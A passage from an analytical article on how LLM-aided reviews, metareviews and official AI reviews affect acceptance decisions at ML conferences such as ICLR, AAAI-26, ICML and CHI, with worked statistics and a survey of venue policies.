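Sharma and colleagues conclude that human reviews remain more influential. The pattern suggests that area chairs discount some of the generous scores, but it could have other causes.

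### Why a match isn't the same as influence

Suppose three human reviewers give a paper a 3, a 5 and a 5, and an LLM-aided review gives it a 6. The area chair weights the four scores equally, gets an average of 4.75, and rejects the paper. Only the LLM-aided score fails to match the decision, even though the area chair didn't discount it, because the three lower scores outweighed it. A 5 in its place would have lowered the average to 4.5, and that difference might have mattered for a slightly stronger paper.

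An LLM-aided review's score can also match the decision even if the area chair never read the review, for example when every reviewer gives the paper an 8.

Slightly generous scoring is enough to explain the whole gap. The 3.9-point difference in matches would arise if 4 in every 100 LLM-aided reviews gave a rejected paper a 6 where a human would have given it a 5. This would raise the average LLM-aided score by 0.04 points, much less than the 0.24 that Sharma and colleagues measured.

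The discussion period could also widen the gap. OpenReview overwrites the original scores, so the researchers saw only the final ones. Reviewers who take part in the discussion may move their scores towards the emerging decision. If reviewers who rely on LLMs are less likely to return for the discussion, their scores will match the decision less often, even if area chairs don't discount their reviews.

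A better test would predict decisions from the human and LLM-aided scores separately and compare how much weight each gets. Sharma and colleagues' regression can't do this because it combines all the scores into one average, but Baumann and colleagues' results for ICLR 2026 allow a rough version. ICLR had reset that year's scores to their values before the authors' responses, so reviewers couldn't have adjusted them to fit the decision.

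Among 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the average human score had a correlation of 0.505 with the decision. For the average score from reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, the correlation was 0.435, and for the average of all reviews it was 0.608. If the human and AI averages vary equally and count equally in the overall average, the correlation *ρ* between them follows from

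0.608 = (0.505 + 0.435) / √(2(1 + *ρ*)),

which gives *ρ* ≈ 0.20. In a regression that includes both averages, their weights are then in the ratio

(0.435 − 0.20 × 0.505) / (0.505 − 0.20 × 0.435) ≈ 0.80.

The AI-generated reviews therefore get about four fifths of the weight of the human ones. The true discount could be even smaller, because an area chair who reads the paper will tend to agree with the more accurate scores, and that alone could give the human scores more weight.

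These figures suggest that area chairs did not ignore the AI-generated reviews. If they had, the AI scores would have had to match decisions almost as well as the human scores did just by tracking paper quality. The estimate is crude, though. Researchers often withdraw low-scoring papers, which distorts the correlations among the remaining papers. Humans may also have chosen many of the scores in the reviews that Pangram flagged. And after that year's leak, ICLR gave every paper a new area chair, who may have relied on the scores more than usual.

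### Discounting and the rise in acceptance

Russo Latona and colleagues found that papers with one LLM-aided review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers without one. This could be true even if LLM-aided scores often didn't change area chairs' decisions. If 100 papers heading for rejection each got a generous LLM-aided score, and area chairs accepted three of them as a result, there would be 97 mismatches in the alignment analysis and three extra acceptances in a study of acceptance rates.

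The acceptance study can't show how large the discount is. Suppose an area chair gives an LLM-aided score a weight *w*, where a human score has a weight of 1. If the LLM-aided score is 0.14 points too high, as at ICLR 2024, and the paper has three human scores as well, the weighted average rises by

0.14*w* / (3 + *w*).

The score shift is 0.035 points if area chairs give LLM-aided reviews full weight and 0.02 points if they give them half weight. Near the acceptance line, the first would raise the acceptance rate by roughly 0.8 percentage points and the second by roughly 0.4. Both fall within the study's confidence interval of about 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. If area chairs ignored LLM-aided reviews, the expected gain would be zero, which the interval only just excludes, and imperfect matching could account for the difference. Both studies are therefore consistent with either partial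 discounting or none.

### What committee members said at AAAI-26

The official AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference came without scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) asked committee members whether the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the submission. 13.8% said it had, 55.6% said it hadn't, and the rest were neutral.

Even so, 46.6% of respondents agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. Another question found that 49.4% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews assessed a paper's novelty and importance poorly, and these matter a great deal to an area chair with a borderline paper.

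The survey contains almost nothing about area chairs. Of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers, 117 from senior committee members and only 12 from area chairs. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. For papers that passed the first phase, the survey went out at the start of the authors' response period, before the discussion and the final decision, so it couldn't capture any later influence of the AI review.

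Even if AI reviews change only a small share of opinions, they could affect many papers. If four committee members read each AI review and each has an independent 13.8% chance of changing their mind, at least one will do so on 45% of papers. Some of those changes would be improvements, for example when the AI review points out a real error.

People can also report only the influence they notice. A committee member who reads the AI's list of weaknesses before forming a view may believe they would have reached the same one without it.

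### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for a number or opinion seen early to pull later judgment towards it. A reviewer who gets a 7 from an LLM and adjusts it downwards might stop at 6, when they would have given a 5 on their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should check it. An area chair shows it if they repeat an AI review's claim that a proof is wrong without looking at the proof.

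The slightly inflated scores in LLM-aided ICLR reviews are consistent with anchoring. This inflation could occur if every reviewer who used an LLM moved 15% of the way towards a score like GPT-4o's, but also if a few reviewers copied such a score outright. Anecdotally, one respondent to the ICML survey admitted that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

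No published experiment appears to have tested either bias by showing an AI review to randomly chosen reviewers or area chairs and withholding it from the rest. AAAI-26 had no comparison group because every paper got an AI review. The ICML experiment randomized the rules on LLM use, but no one knows what each reviewer's LLM produced.

Kim and colleagues describe the closest experiment, a randomized study of over 20,000 reviews that Thakkar and colleagues ran at ICLR 2025. Some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Of those, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised reviews more informative. This shows that reviewers act on AI suggestions, at least about how to improve a review. The tool did not judge the papers themselves, so the study can't show whether an AI's verdict would have swayed reviewers.

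In other expert fields, such as medicine and law, Arous and colleagues cite some studies in which AI advice improved people's decisions and others in which it made no difference or led them to wrong ones. Trusting the AI too much or too little could cause problems. One remedy they mention is hiding the AI's output until the person has formed an initial judgment, which earlier work found encourages active engagement. None of this provides an estimate that applies to area chairs, who read several human opinions alongside any AI review.

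### How often area chairs overrule the scores

An area chair who wants to discount a generous score has to be willing to depart from the average, but five of the 27 area chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed worried about whether it was appropriate to overrule reviewers. One said, "There are times when I think all the reviewers are wrong", and wasn't sure whether acting on that was still part of the job.

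Public ICLR records include papers accepted against most of their reviewers' advice and papers rejected despite mostly favourable reviews. Counting these cases wouldn't tell us much about how LLMs affect decisions, because an area chair might overrule a score for many reasons. It would be more useful to compare how often area chairs overrule LLM-aided reviews and human reviews whose scores are equally far from the average.

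Average scores give a rough idea of how closely decisions follow the reviewers. In the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews, the average score across all reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.884, so the rejected paper had the higher average in about 12% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. At ICLR 2019 and 2021, the figure was about 4.5%. The 2026 scores were frozen before authors responded to their reviews, and a good response could persuade an area chair without changing the score, so the increase doesn't show that area chairs have become more willing to overrule reviewers.

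Area chairs may also apply different standards in different fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% across 146 topics. Knowing a paper's topic improved predictions of its acceptance even after accounting for its score and year. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6.2 percentage points between two topics.

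That is twice the estimated effect of an LLM-aided review, although chance must account for some of it when topics are small. Papers with equal scores may also differ in quality, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. It does show that area chairs can depart from the scores, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to how the reviews were written.

Discussion doesn't seem to filter out weak reviews very well either. If it corrected bad scores, the two committees' average scores in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment should have agreed more after discussion than before. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.575 between the committees' initial averages and 0.586 between their final ones, so the reviewers' revisions did very little to reduce the noise. However, those reviews predate ChatGPT, and an area chair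 can disregard a score that the reviewer refuses to change.

### Journal editors

Journal editors often have no scores to average or overrule, but they can act on some criticisms in a report and set aside others. A weak LLM report might therefore do harm through the revisions it requests. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 write reports on 31 *Nature Communications* papers. Its reports averaged 1,306 words, compared with 550 for human reports. Across the journal and ICLR papers, a GPT-5 review typically raised 36 separate points and a human review 11. GPT-5 recommended an action for every weakness it listed, while human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. The AI reviews more often asked for further experiments or analyses, while the human reviews more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text. An editor who forwarded every request could give the authors months of extra work without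 changing the final decision.

Ignoring such a report entirely would also lose useful criticism. On the journal papers, GPT-5's reports covered 33% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human report covered 14% of those raised by the other human reviewers. Much of this advantage comes from length. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the same number of points, GPT-5 did about as well as a human across the two venues. It was also better at finding serious problems than minor ones, and covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential.

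Publishers' rules mostly address reviewers. Of the 48 leading medical journals that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed in May 2026, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI. An editor at one of those journals who suspects that AI wrote a report has to handle a possible rule violation as well as decide how much to trust the report. The survey didn't cover what publishers tell editors to do in such cases. In a 2024 study cited by Fichtl and colleagues, Mollaki found that only two of ten publishers mentioned AI in their peer review policies. She argued that written rules aren't enough without a transparent process for detecting and investigating violations and excluding the reviewers responsible.

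These studies provide no evidence about what editors decide. Fichtl and colleagues generated their reports for research, using papers that the journal had already accepted, so no editor used the reports. The conference studies don't cover journals. None of the studies measured whether editors notice LLM-written reports or give less weight to reports they suspect an LLM wrote.

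## What changes when the area chair uses an LLM?

An area chair who misuses an LLM can harm a paper more than a reviewer who does, because each paper gets only one metareview. Other reviewers can outvote a reviewer who copies a bad verdict from a model, but the main check on an area chair who copies one is a senior area chair, who has many other papers' metareviews to read.

At ICLR, papers with LLM-aided metareviews were accepted somewhat more often than expected from their scores. Limited evidence suggests that most area chairs still made the decision themselves.

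### What area chairs use LLMs for

Suppose three reviewers give a paper a 6, and a fourth gives it a 3 because the main proof fails in a common case. Before deciding, the area chair might ask an LLM to summarize the reviews, without asking it whether to accept the paper. If the summary mentions only "some concerns about the theory", the area chair may accept a paper with a broken proof.

Another area chair might decide first and have the model write up the reasons. This can't change the decision directly, but it removes a check on it. An area chair who has to explain why the failed proof doesn't matter may discover that it does. One who leaves the explanation to an LLM may not, because the LLM can produce a plausible justification for either decision.

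An area chair could also paste in the reviews and ask the model whether to accept the paper. Any of these uses can leave the same kind of text in the metareview, so a detector can't tell them apart.

In the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 of the 160 area chairs who responded (46.9%) said they had used an LLM for their duties, and 72 of those described how.

| Use | Share of the 72 area chairs |
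|---|---|
| Editing or polishing text | 47.2% |
| Synthesizing the reviews during the discussion | 45.8% |
| Understanding papers | 16.7% |
| Checking metareviews for completeness or accuracy | 13.9% |
| Dealing with authors' replies | 12.5% |
| Expanding notes into full text | 8.3% |
| Identifying papers' strengths and weaknesses | 8.3% |
| Drafting parts of metareviews | 5.6% |

The reported uses don't include asking an LLM for a decision. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an area chair who had let a model decide had little reason to mention it. An LLM asked to synthesize four reviews can also easily produce a recommendation that the area chair didn't ask for.

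Of the area chairs who used an LLM, 50.7% said it made them more confident in their evaluations, and 68.5% said it improved their metareviews. The survey didn't compare these beliefs with the quality of the chairs' decisions. Among those who avoided LLMs and explained why, 23.2% wanted to protect their independent judgment or sense of responsibility. Others thought checking a model's work would take as long as doing the work themselves.

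### LLM-aided metareviews and acceptance

Sharma and colleagues applied their word-frequency method to ICLR metareviews from 2023 to 2025. The share with substantial LLM text rose over the period to about 49% in 2025. This is close to the share of area chairs who reported using an LLM in the ICML survey, but the two figures come from different conferences and measure different things.

The 49% estimate is uncertain because metareviews can be very short. In a 100-word metareview, the 15% threshold is only about 15 words of LLM text. The method's reference samples were also computer science abstracts and LLM paraphrases of them, which don't read much like metareviews. A constant rate of false alarms couldn't explain the increase over time, but it could make the 49% too high.

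The same researchers then tested whether LLM-aided metareviews were associated with different decisions. They ran a regression on ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers that controlled for mean score, disagreement among reviewers and research area. The coefficient for LLM-aided metareviews was 0.214, so papers with them had about 24% higher odds of acceptance (*e*^0.214 ≈ 1.24). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%.

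By the same regression, a paper would gain about as much if one of its four reviewers raised their score by a quarter of a point. The measured association is therefore no larger than the one expected from a typical LLM-aided review, even though a metareview could have far more influence than a review.

Like the interval for the mean score, the published 95% confidence interval for this coefficient, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow for an ordinary logistic regression on this many papers. The precision of such a coefficient depends on how uncertain each decision is and how evenly the papers divide between LLM-aided and human metareviews. Even if every decision were a coin flip and the papers divided exactly in half, the standard error would be at least

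√(1 / (*n* × ¼ × ¼)) = 4/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of papers. The two conferences had 19,076 papers in total, which gives a minimum of 0.029. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.005, which would require more than 600,000 papers.

Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they computed the interval. It could be this narrow because they refit the regression on many random resamples of the papers and mistakenly reported the precision of the average coefficient instead of the spread of the coefficients, but this is only a guess.

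The true standard error is probably about 0.05 or 0.06, because scores make the decisions on most papers easy to predict, and those papers add little information. The interval would then run from about 0.1 to 0.33, which corresponds to 10% to 40% higher odds. It should be wider still, since each area chair handles many papers and probably treats them similarly. The association would likely remain after this correction, but its size is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

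### When GPT-4o makes the decision

If area chairs were asking an LLM for the verdict, their decisions should resemble the LLM's. To test this, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 300 ICLR 2025 papers, dropped the 70 withdrawn papers, which had no metareview, and gave GPT-4o the reviews of the other 230. They call the results fully LLM-generated metareviews, but the prompt asked only for a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject), with no written summary or reasons.

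| | Human metareview | LLM-aided metareview | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 108 | 122 | 230 |
| Accepted by ICLR | 40.7% | 51.6% | 46.5% |
| Accepted by GPT-4o | 17.6% | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| Same decision | 76.9% | 68.9% | 72.6% |

GPT-4o accepted 44 of the 107 papers that ICLR accepted and rejected the other 63. It accepted none that ICLR rejected, but this is not very impressive, because anyone who accepted only the papers with the highest scores would rarely disagree with the conference about them.

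GPT-4o was generous when it reviewed papers itself, giving nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, but harsh when it judged papers from others' reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it takes the rating scale too literally. ICLR labels an 8 simply as "accept", but reviewers generally give that score only to very good papers. A model that follows the label literally may give too many high scores as a reviewer and require too many as an area chair.

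These results are evidence against area chairs simply delegating the decision to an LLM. Area chairs who handed the decision to a model like GPT-4o would have accepted fewer papers, but those with LLM-aided metareviews accepted more. GPT-4o also agreed with them less often than with the area chairs who wrote their own metareviews. Part of that gap arises because a harsh model disagrees more with any group that accepts more papers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, is still lower for the LLM-aided group (0.39 against 0.47), though with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

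However, the test covers only one model, GPT-4o, and one prompt. The model didn't see the papers themselves, and the prompt didn't mention the conference's acceptance rate. An area chair who told the model that about a third of papers get in, or hinted at the answer they wanted, might have got a much more lenient verdict.

An older experiment shows how much the prompt can change an LLM's decisions. In *Exploring AI's Role in Summarizing Scientific Reviews*, an undated post by the cloud-computing company Lambda Labs, GPT-3.5 read the reviews of 100 NeurIPS 2022 papers, half of which had been accepted. It accepted all 50 of the accepted papers but rejected only 40% of the other 50, the opposite of GPT-4o's error. That rejection rate fell to 16% when the prompt told the model to be certain. It rose to 50% when the prompt instead asked for a strictness of 0.9 out of 1, and to 70% when the reviewers'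 ratings were also removed.

GPT-3.5 was dated by ICLR 2025, so GPT-4o is the better guide to what area chairs would have used. But because the two models differ, Sharma and colleagues have ruled out little more than wholesale delegation to a model as harsh as their GPT-4o setup. Some area chairs may still have asked a more lenient model, or followed a model's advice only when undecided.

### Other reasons for the higher acceptance rate

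Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs more for acceptances, where a summary of the reviews is often enough, and write rejections themselves because these need more detailed criticism. If so, area chairs would be making the decision before they use the LLM.

A small difference in how often area chairs use an LLM for acceptances and for rejections would be enough to produce the whole association. An odds ratio is the same in both directions, so the result also means that, among papers with similar scores, accepted ones had 24% higher odds of getting an LLM-aided metareview. If area chairs used an LLM for 47% of rejections and 52% of acceptances, the odds would differ by about that much, even if LLMs hadn't changed any decisions.

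They also note that lenient area chairs may use LLMs more. As with the comparisons of reviewers, the regression can't separate the effect of using an LLM from differences between the people who use one and those who don't.

The detector could also make LLM-aided metareviews look lenient. Metareviews that recommend acceptance contain more praise, and LLMs overuse certain words of praise, so the detector may wrongly flag more human-written acceptances than rejections. The regression pools two years without controlling for the year. LLM use was higher in 2025, so any change in how readily ICLR accepted papers with a given score would get mixed up with the effect of LLMs.

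Selective use seems the most natural of these explanations, since it requires only a small difference in habits and fits what area chairs say they use LLMs for. Nobody has tested it directly. It would also be the least worrying explanation for authors, because the area chair would still make the decision.

### Conflicting reviews and minority objections

An area chair who still makes the decision can be misled by a bad LLM summary, and the risk is highest when reviewers disagree. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research, concludes that when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution, LLMs often write "diluted compromises" instead of taking a position. In the example of the disputed proof, a compromise such as "solid work with minor theoretical concerns" is wrong whichever side is right, because the objection is major if the proof fails and should carry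 no weight if it holds.

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLM-written metareviews handle conflicting reviewer comments. They first used an LLM to sort the comments by topic and label them as positive, neutral or negative. Soundness received both positive and negative comments in 42% of papers, and novelty did in 54%. These figures probably overstate disagreement between reviewers, because they count a conflict even when the same reviewer made both comments.

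Two people then rated metareviews of 104 papers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. Four setups based on earlier methods scored between 3.6 and 3.9 for coherence, but only 2.4 to 3.6 for recognizing disagreement and 2.5 to 3.1 for resolving it. So the metareviews often read well even when they handled disagreement badly, which makes the problem harder for a busy area chair to notice. The researchers didn't report ratings for metareviews by human area chairs, which may have the same weakness.

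Their own system scored 4.6 for recognizing disagreement and 4.2 for resolving it. It has an LLM rate each comment from 1 to 5 on how specific, rational, well justified and plausible it is, and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1. When comments on a topic conflict, the system gives less weight to those that score below 0.5. It then multiplies each weight by a quality score for the whole review and passes the weighted comments to the model that writes the metareview.

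This could still bury the objection to the proof. Suppose the fourth reviewer points out the failure in one terse sentence, and the LLM gives it a 4 for being specific, a 3 for rationality, a 1 for justification and a 3 for plausibility. The converted average is

(0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.44,

just below the cutoff. If it is the only comment on soundness that falls below 0.5, the formula halves its weight, however narrowly it missed. Three longer comments praising the theory could keep their full weight. A low quality score for the fourth review would reduce the objection's influence further.

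Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underplay minority opinions that identify important flaws. The system rates how well a comment is argued but doesn't check the paper to see whether the flaw it describes is real. It might also favour LLM-written reviews, which tend to be long and specific, though the study doesn't test this.

Other tools are designed to point out disagreements without settling them. *AI4Research* (2025), another survey, describes a dataset for detecting contradictions between pairs of reviews, and a "distinctiveness score" for separating views that reviewers share from those that only one reviewer expresses. For the disputed proof, a warning that only one reviewer raised the objection would be more useful than a smooth summary. Fichtl and colleagues likewise recommend using AI to show chairs where reviewers agree and disagree, but not to automate acceptance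 decisions.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a similar shift in how researchers design these systems. Some early ones predicted whether a paper would be accepted, then wrote a metareview to match that prediction. A 2026 system by Purkayastha and colleagues instead lets the area chair discuss the reviews with a model. This makes it easier to ask about a particular reviewer's objections, but the area chair still has to think of asking.

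None of these studies measures how often a summary omits a decisive objection, or how often that omission changes the area chair's decision.

### AAAI's discussion summaries

As part of AAAI's official process, a pilot programme gives metareviewers LLM summaries of the discussions between authors and reviewers, as well as the AI reviews, according to Sharma and colleagues. These summaries arrive late in the process, when an area chair may be deciding whether the authors have answered an objection. If a summary includes the line "the authors addressed the reviewer's concerns", the area chair could treat the objection as resolved even if the reviewer never accepted the answer.

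No one appears to have published an evaluation of the summaries. The survey by Biswas and colleagues asked about individual reviews, and very few area chairs answered it. Some respondents liked the idea of using AI for such summaries, but this doesn't show how well the summaries work.

The closest evidence comes from AAAI's review system, which also has to condense a larger set of findings. Separate stages look for different kinds of problems, and the model then combines the results into one review. Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers in which they had planted five kinds of error. For four kinds, the final review caught slightly more errors than the stage designed to find them. But condensing lost some criticism of a paper's significance, which often matters most for a borderline paper. The specialized stage caught 53% of the 154 errors of this kind, and the final review mentioned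 only 45%.

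## Which rules keep an LLM's verdict away from the decision?

No rule in use keeps an LLM's verdict entirely away from the decision. A conference can easily keep an inflated AI score out of the average by not asking the model for a score. It is harder to stop an area chair from trusting a long, confident review more than it deserves, and harder still to stop a reviewer from adopting a model's assessment and submitting it as their own. Venues have tried leaving out the score, forbidding reviewers to ask a model for its assessment, and using the model only to comment on reviews. One proposal would use a model only to decide which papers get an extra human reviewer.

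### Leaving out the score at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to add an official AI review to every paper in full review, 22,977 in all. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, instructed the model to write a factual review with no score or recommendation. The labelled review replaced no human reviewer. Each paper went through these steps:

1. Software converted the PDF into text that preserved equations and tables, because the model had misread both in early tests.
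2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
3. GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. It compared the draft with the paper, listed unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised the draft.
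5. A second model, o4-mini, checked the final review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities. People then read every review it had flagged.

The team checked the output for the first 30% of papers by hand before processing the rest. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. OpenAI agreed not to keep the papers or reviews. The team hasn't published the exact prompts, to keep authors from tailoring papers to them.

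The second model had no access to the papers, so it could catch an insult but not a false claim about a proof. The process relied mostly on GPT-5 checking its own draft for false claims, and that check could easily miss a mistake GPT-5 makes consistently.

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, each paper had an AI review and at least two human reviews. Senior committee members and area chairs could read all of them when deciding which papers should continue. Those papers then got more human reviews, and their authors could respond to the AI review before the final discussion. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not reply. A false criticism from the AI could therefore do the most harm in that phase, when a paper also had the fewest human reviews to contradict it.

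### How well the AAAI system finds errors

Biswas and colleagues tested whether reviews caught planted errors, using 120 papers from the previous year's conference. An LLM put one error in each of 783 copies of these papers, and another LLM judged whether the review had found it. For comparison, the researchers also generated reviews with a single prompt.

| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
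|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages clearly helped. But the test counts only the planted errors a review finds, not its false criticisms, so a review that lists more complaints has more chances to succeed. On the conference survey's scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38).

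The system did worst on significance, which fits respondents' complaints about its judgment of novelty and importance. This may be because GPT-5 was instructed to ignore preprints when looking for related work, and in a fast-moving field, a paper's closest competitor may still be a preprint. Even so, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20.2% did not.

### Can a review without a score sway a decision?

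An AI review without a score can't directly raise a paper's average, but it can still convey a verdict. An area chair can guess a score from the text, much as the second model did in Ye and colleagues' simulation. A review that reports a broken proof, for example, reads like a rejection even without a low score.

The AI review can also change the human scores. Suppose three reviewers read it and each raises their score by half a point. The average rises by half a point, as it would if the conference had added an AI score two points above the original human average. To the area chair, the three human scores would seem to support each other, even though the AI review had raised all of them. In the survey, few committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation, but some may not have noticed.

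AAAI's AI reviews had no confidence rating either, but their thoroughness could have a similar effect. Survey respondents rated them 0.48 points more thorough than human reviews, which could matter to area chairs who rely on long, detailed reviews when reviewers disagree. Some respondents worried that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

AAAI's approach still avoids two problems of undisclosed LLM use, because every paper got a review from the same system and area chairs knew which review it was. Some respondents valued the AI review as an impartial safeguard against inconsistent or malicious human reviewers.

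### Reserving judgment for people at ICML

ICML 2026 tried to keep reviewers from using LLMs to judge papers. Its conservative policy, Policy A, banned LLMs except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Its permissive policy, Policy B, let reviewers use LLMs to find related work, understand the paper and polish text, but not to assess the paper, write a summary, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors.

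ICML also gave Policy B reviewers an example workflow. The reviewer reads the paper and asks the model to clarify difficult points. Then, without the model, they write a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgment with three main reasons, and questions for the authors. After that, they use the model again to polish the text. Reviewers who follow this order reach a verdict before a model can suggest one.

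The line between understanding a paper and judging it isn't always clear, though. Policy B allows clarifying questions such as "Does this proof cover the case where the matrix is singular?", but an answer of "no" gives the reviewer a criticism of the paper.

The organisers explain their choice in a December 2025 blog post, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). They report that about 40% of the past reviewers they surveyed strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half said that, as authors, they would require the ban for their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if those who replied were typical.

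The organisers allowed polishing because about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM for it. About 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. But allowing polishing made the policy harder to enforce, because LLM wording in a review no longer shows that the reviewer broke a rule. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they can't realistically enforce every part of the policy and have to rely partly on reviewers' honesty. In the survey after the conference, more than a third of Policy B reviewers admitted to breaking the rules.

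*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on the blog argmin, calls the whole scheme absurd. It argues that conferences keep making the process more onerous, so people naturally hand more of the work to LLMs. Policy B does little to relieve that pressure, because it forbids the shortcuts that would save reviewers the most time. The organisers answer that any single policy would have alienated a large part of the community.

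ICML set a stricter rule for area chairs than for Policy B reviewers, banning generative AI from area chairs' work "in any form". Yet nearly half of the area chairs who answered the later survey said they had used an LLM for their duties. Unless many of them were counting ordinary grammar checkers, the ban didn't stop a large share of area chairs.

ICML also told area chairs to base recommendations on the content of the reviews rather than on average scores. That should limit the damage from an inflated score that the review doesn't justify. It offers less protection when a model also wrote the review, because a model can easily generate plausible reasons for a score of 6. Area chairs couldn't see which policy a reviewer had followed, so they had to judge every review the same way.

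### Bans and confidentiality rules elsewhere

ICML's Policy B is typical in allowing some LLM use. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 63 AI and language technology conferences in May 2026 and found that 32 allowed reviewers to use AI for some purposes, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. The remaining conference, AAAI, fit none of these categories.

CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced one of the stricter bans in 2025. According to *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), it prohibited LLMs for any part of writing a review, even translation. A reviewer suspected of using one risked having their own papers rejected. The computer architecture conference ISCA also bans reviewers from using generative AI tools "in any way whatsoever", according to its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*.

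A total ban on LLM use by reviewers would prevent inflated scores, false confidence and hidden influence if everyone obeyed it. It would also stop reviewers who struggle with English from getting help with their writing that needn't affect their judgment. Reviewers who break the ban have good reason to hide it, so the LLM opinions that still reach an area chair are the ones the chair is least likely to know about.

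Other venues mainly restrict what reviewers can show a model. NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading papers to AI chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). In the survey by Fichtl and colleagues, 15 of the 18 medical journals that allowed some AI use prohibited uploading the manuscript.

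Confidentiality rules make it harder to get an LLM's verdict, since a model that hasn't read the paper has little basis for judging it. But protecting an unpublished paper is a separate aim from protecting human judgment. A reviewer can get the same inflated score without leaking the paper by running a model on their own computer. They can also describe the paper to a chatbot in general terms and ask whether the idea sounds new.

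Such rules can also restrict harmless help. The *Guidance for Reviewers* for NordiCHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference, lets reviewers use AI to make their reviews clearer but bars them from entering any content from the submission. A specific criticism almost always describes something in the paper, so a reviewer who follows the rule strictly could use AI to polish little except the vaguest parts of the review.

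### Screening papers before review at CHI

CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, planned to have an AI tool assess papers before any reviewer had read them. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes an "assisted desk reject" phase, which would reject some papers without full review. The tool assesses each paper for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If the assessment suggests that a paper may not have a realistic chance of acceptance, an associate chair, CHI's equivalent of an area chair, reads the paper along with the assessment and decides. Two more senior organisers must confirm a rejection.

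A person makes every decision in this plan, but the tool determines which papers are considered for early rejection. Reviewers can still reject a weak paper later if the tool rates it too generously. But if the tool rates a strong paper too harshly, the associate chair starts reading it with a negative assessment and no human review to compare it with.

On 27 August 2026, Crichton (2026) reacted with surprise on Mastodon and noted that the phase was meant to remove 40–50% of submissions. CHI had 6,730 submissions in 2026, so that would be roughly 2,700 to 3,400 papers in a year of the same size. The same day, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. AAAI named its model but withheld its prompt, because publishing a prompt could help authors game it.

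Two days later, the organisers published a longer explanation, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which lists the assessment as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". This conflicts with the process page, which describes associate chairs reading the assessment, but the post is more explicit.

The other three tools check that submissions are complete, match papers with associate chairs and reviewers, and flag possible desk rejections for a person to review. Most grounds for desk rejection are simple, such as using the wrong template or leaving author names visible. A few require judgment, such as being "very sloppy" or lacking context in the field's literature. In those cases, a flag could influence the person reviewing it.

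Cox and colleagues acknowledge that having a "human in the loop" isn't enough. They say organisers also have to explain who sees a tool's output and what happens when a person disagrees with it. They defend the tools by arguing that the alternative is an imperfect human process. Automated checks have found references in published NeurIPS and ICLR papers that appear not to exist, and human reviewers had missed them. This is a good argument for narrow checks whose results a person can verify in a minute, but a much weaker one for using the tools to assess originality.

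### Giving reviewers feedback at ICLR 2025

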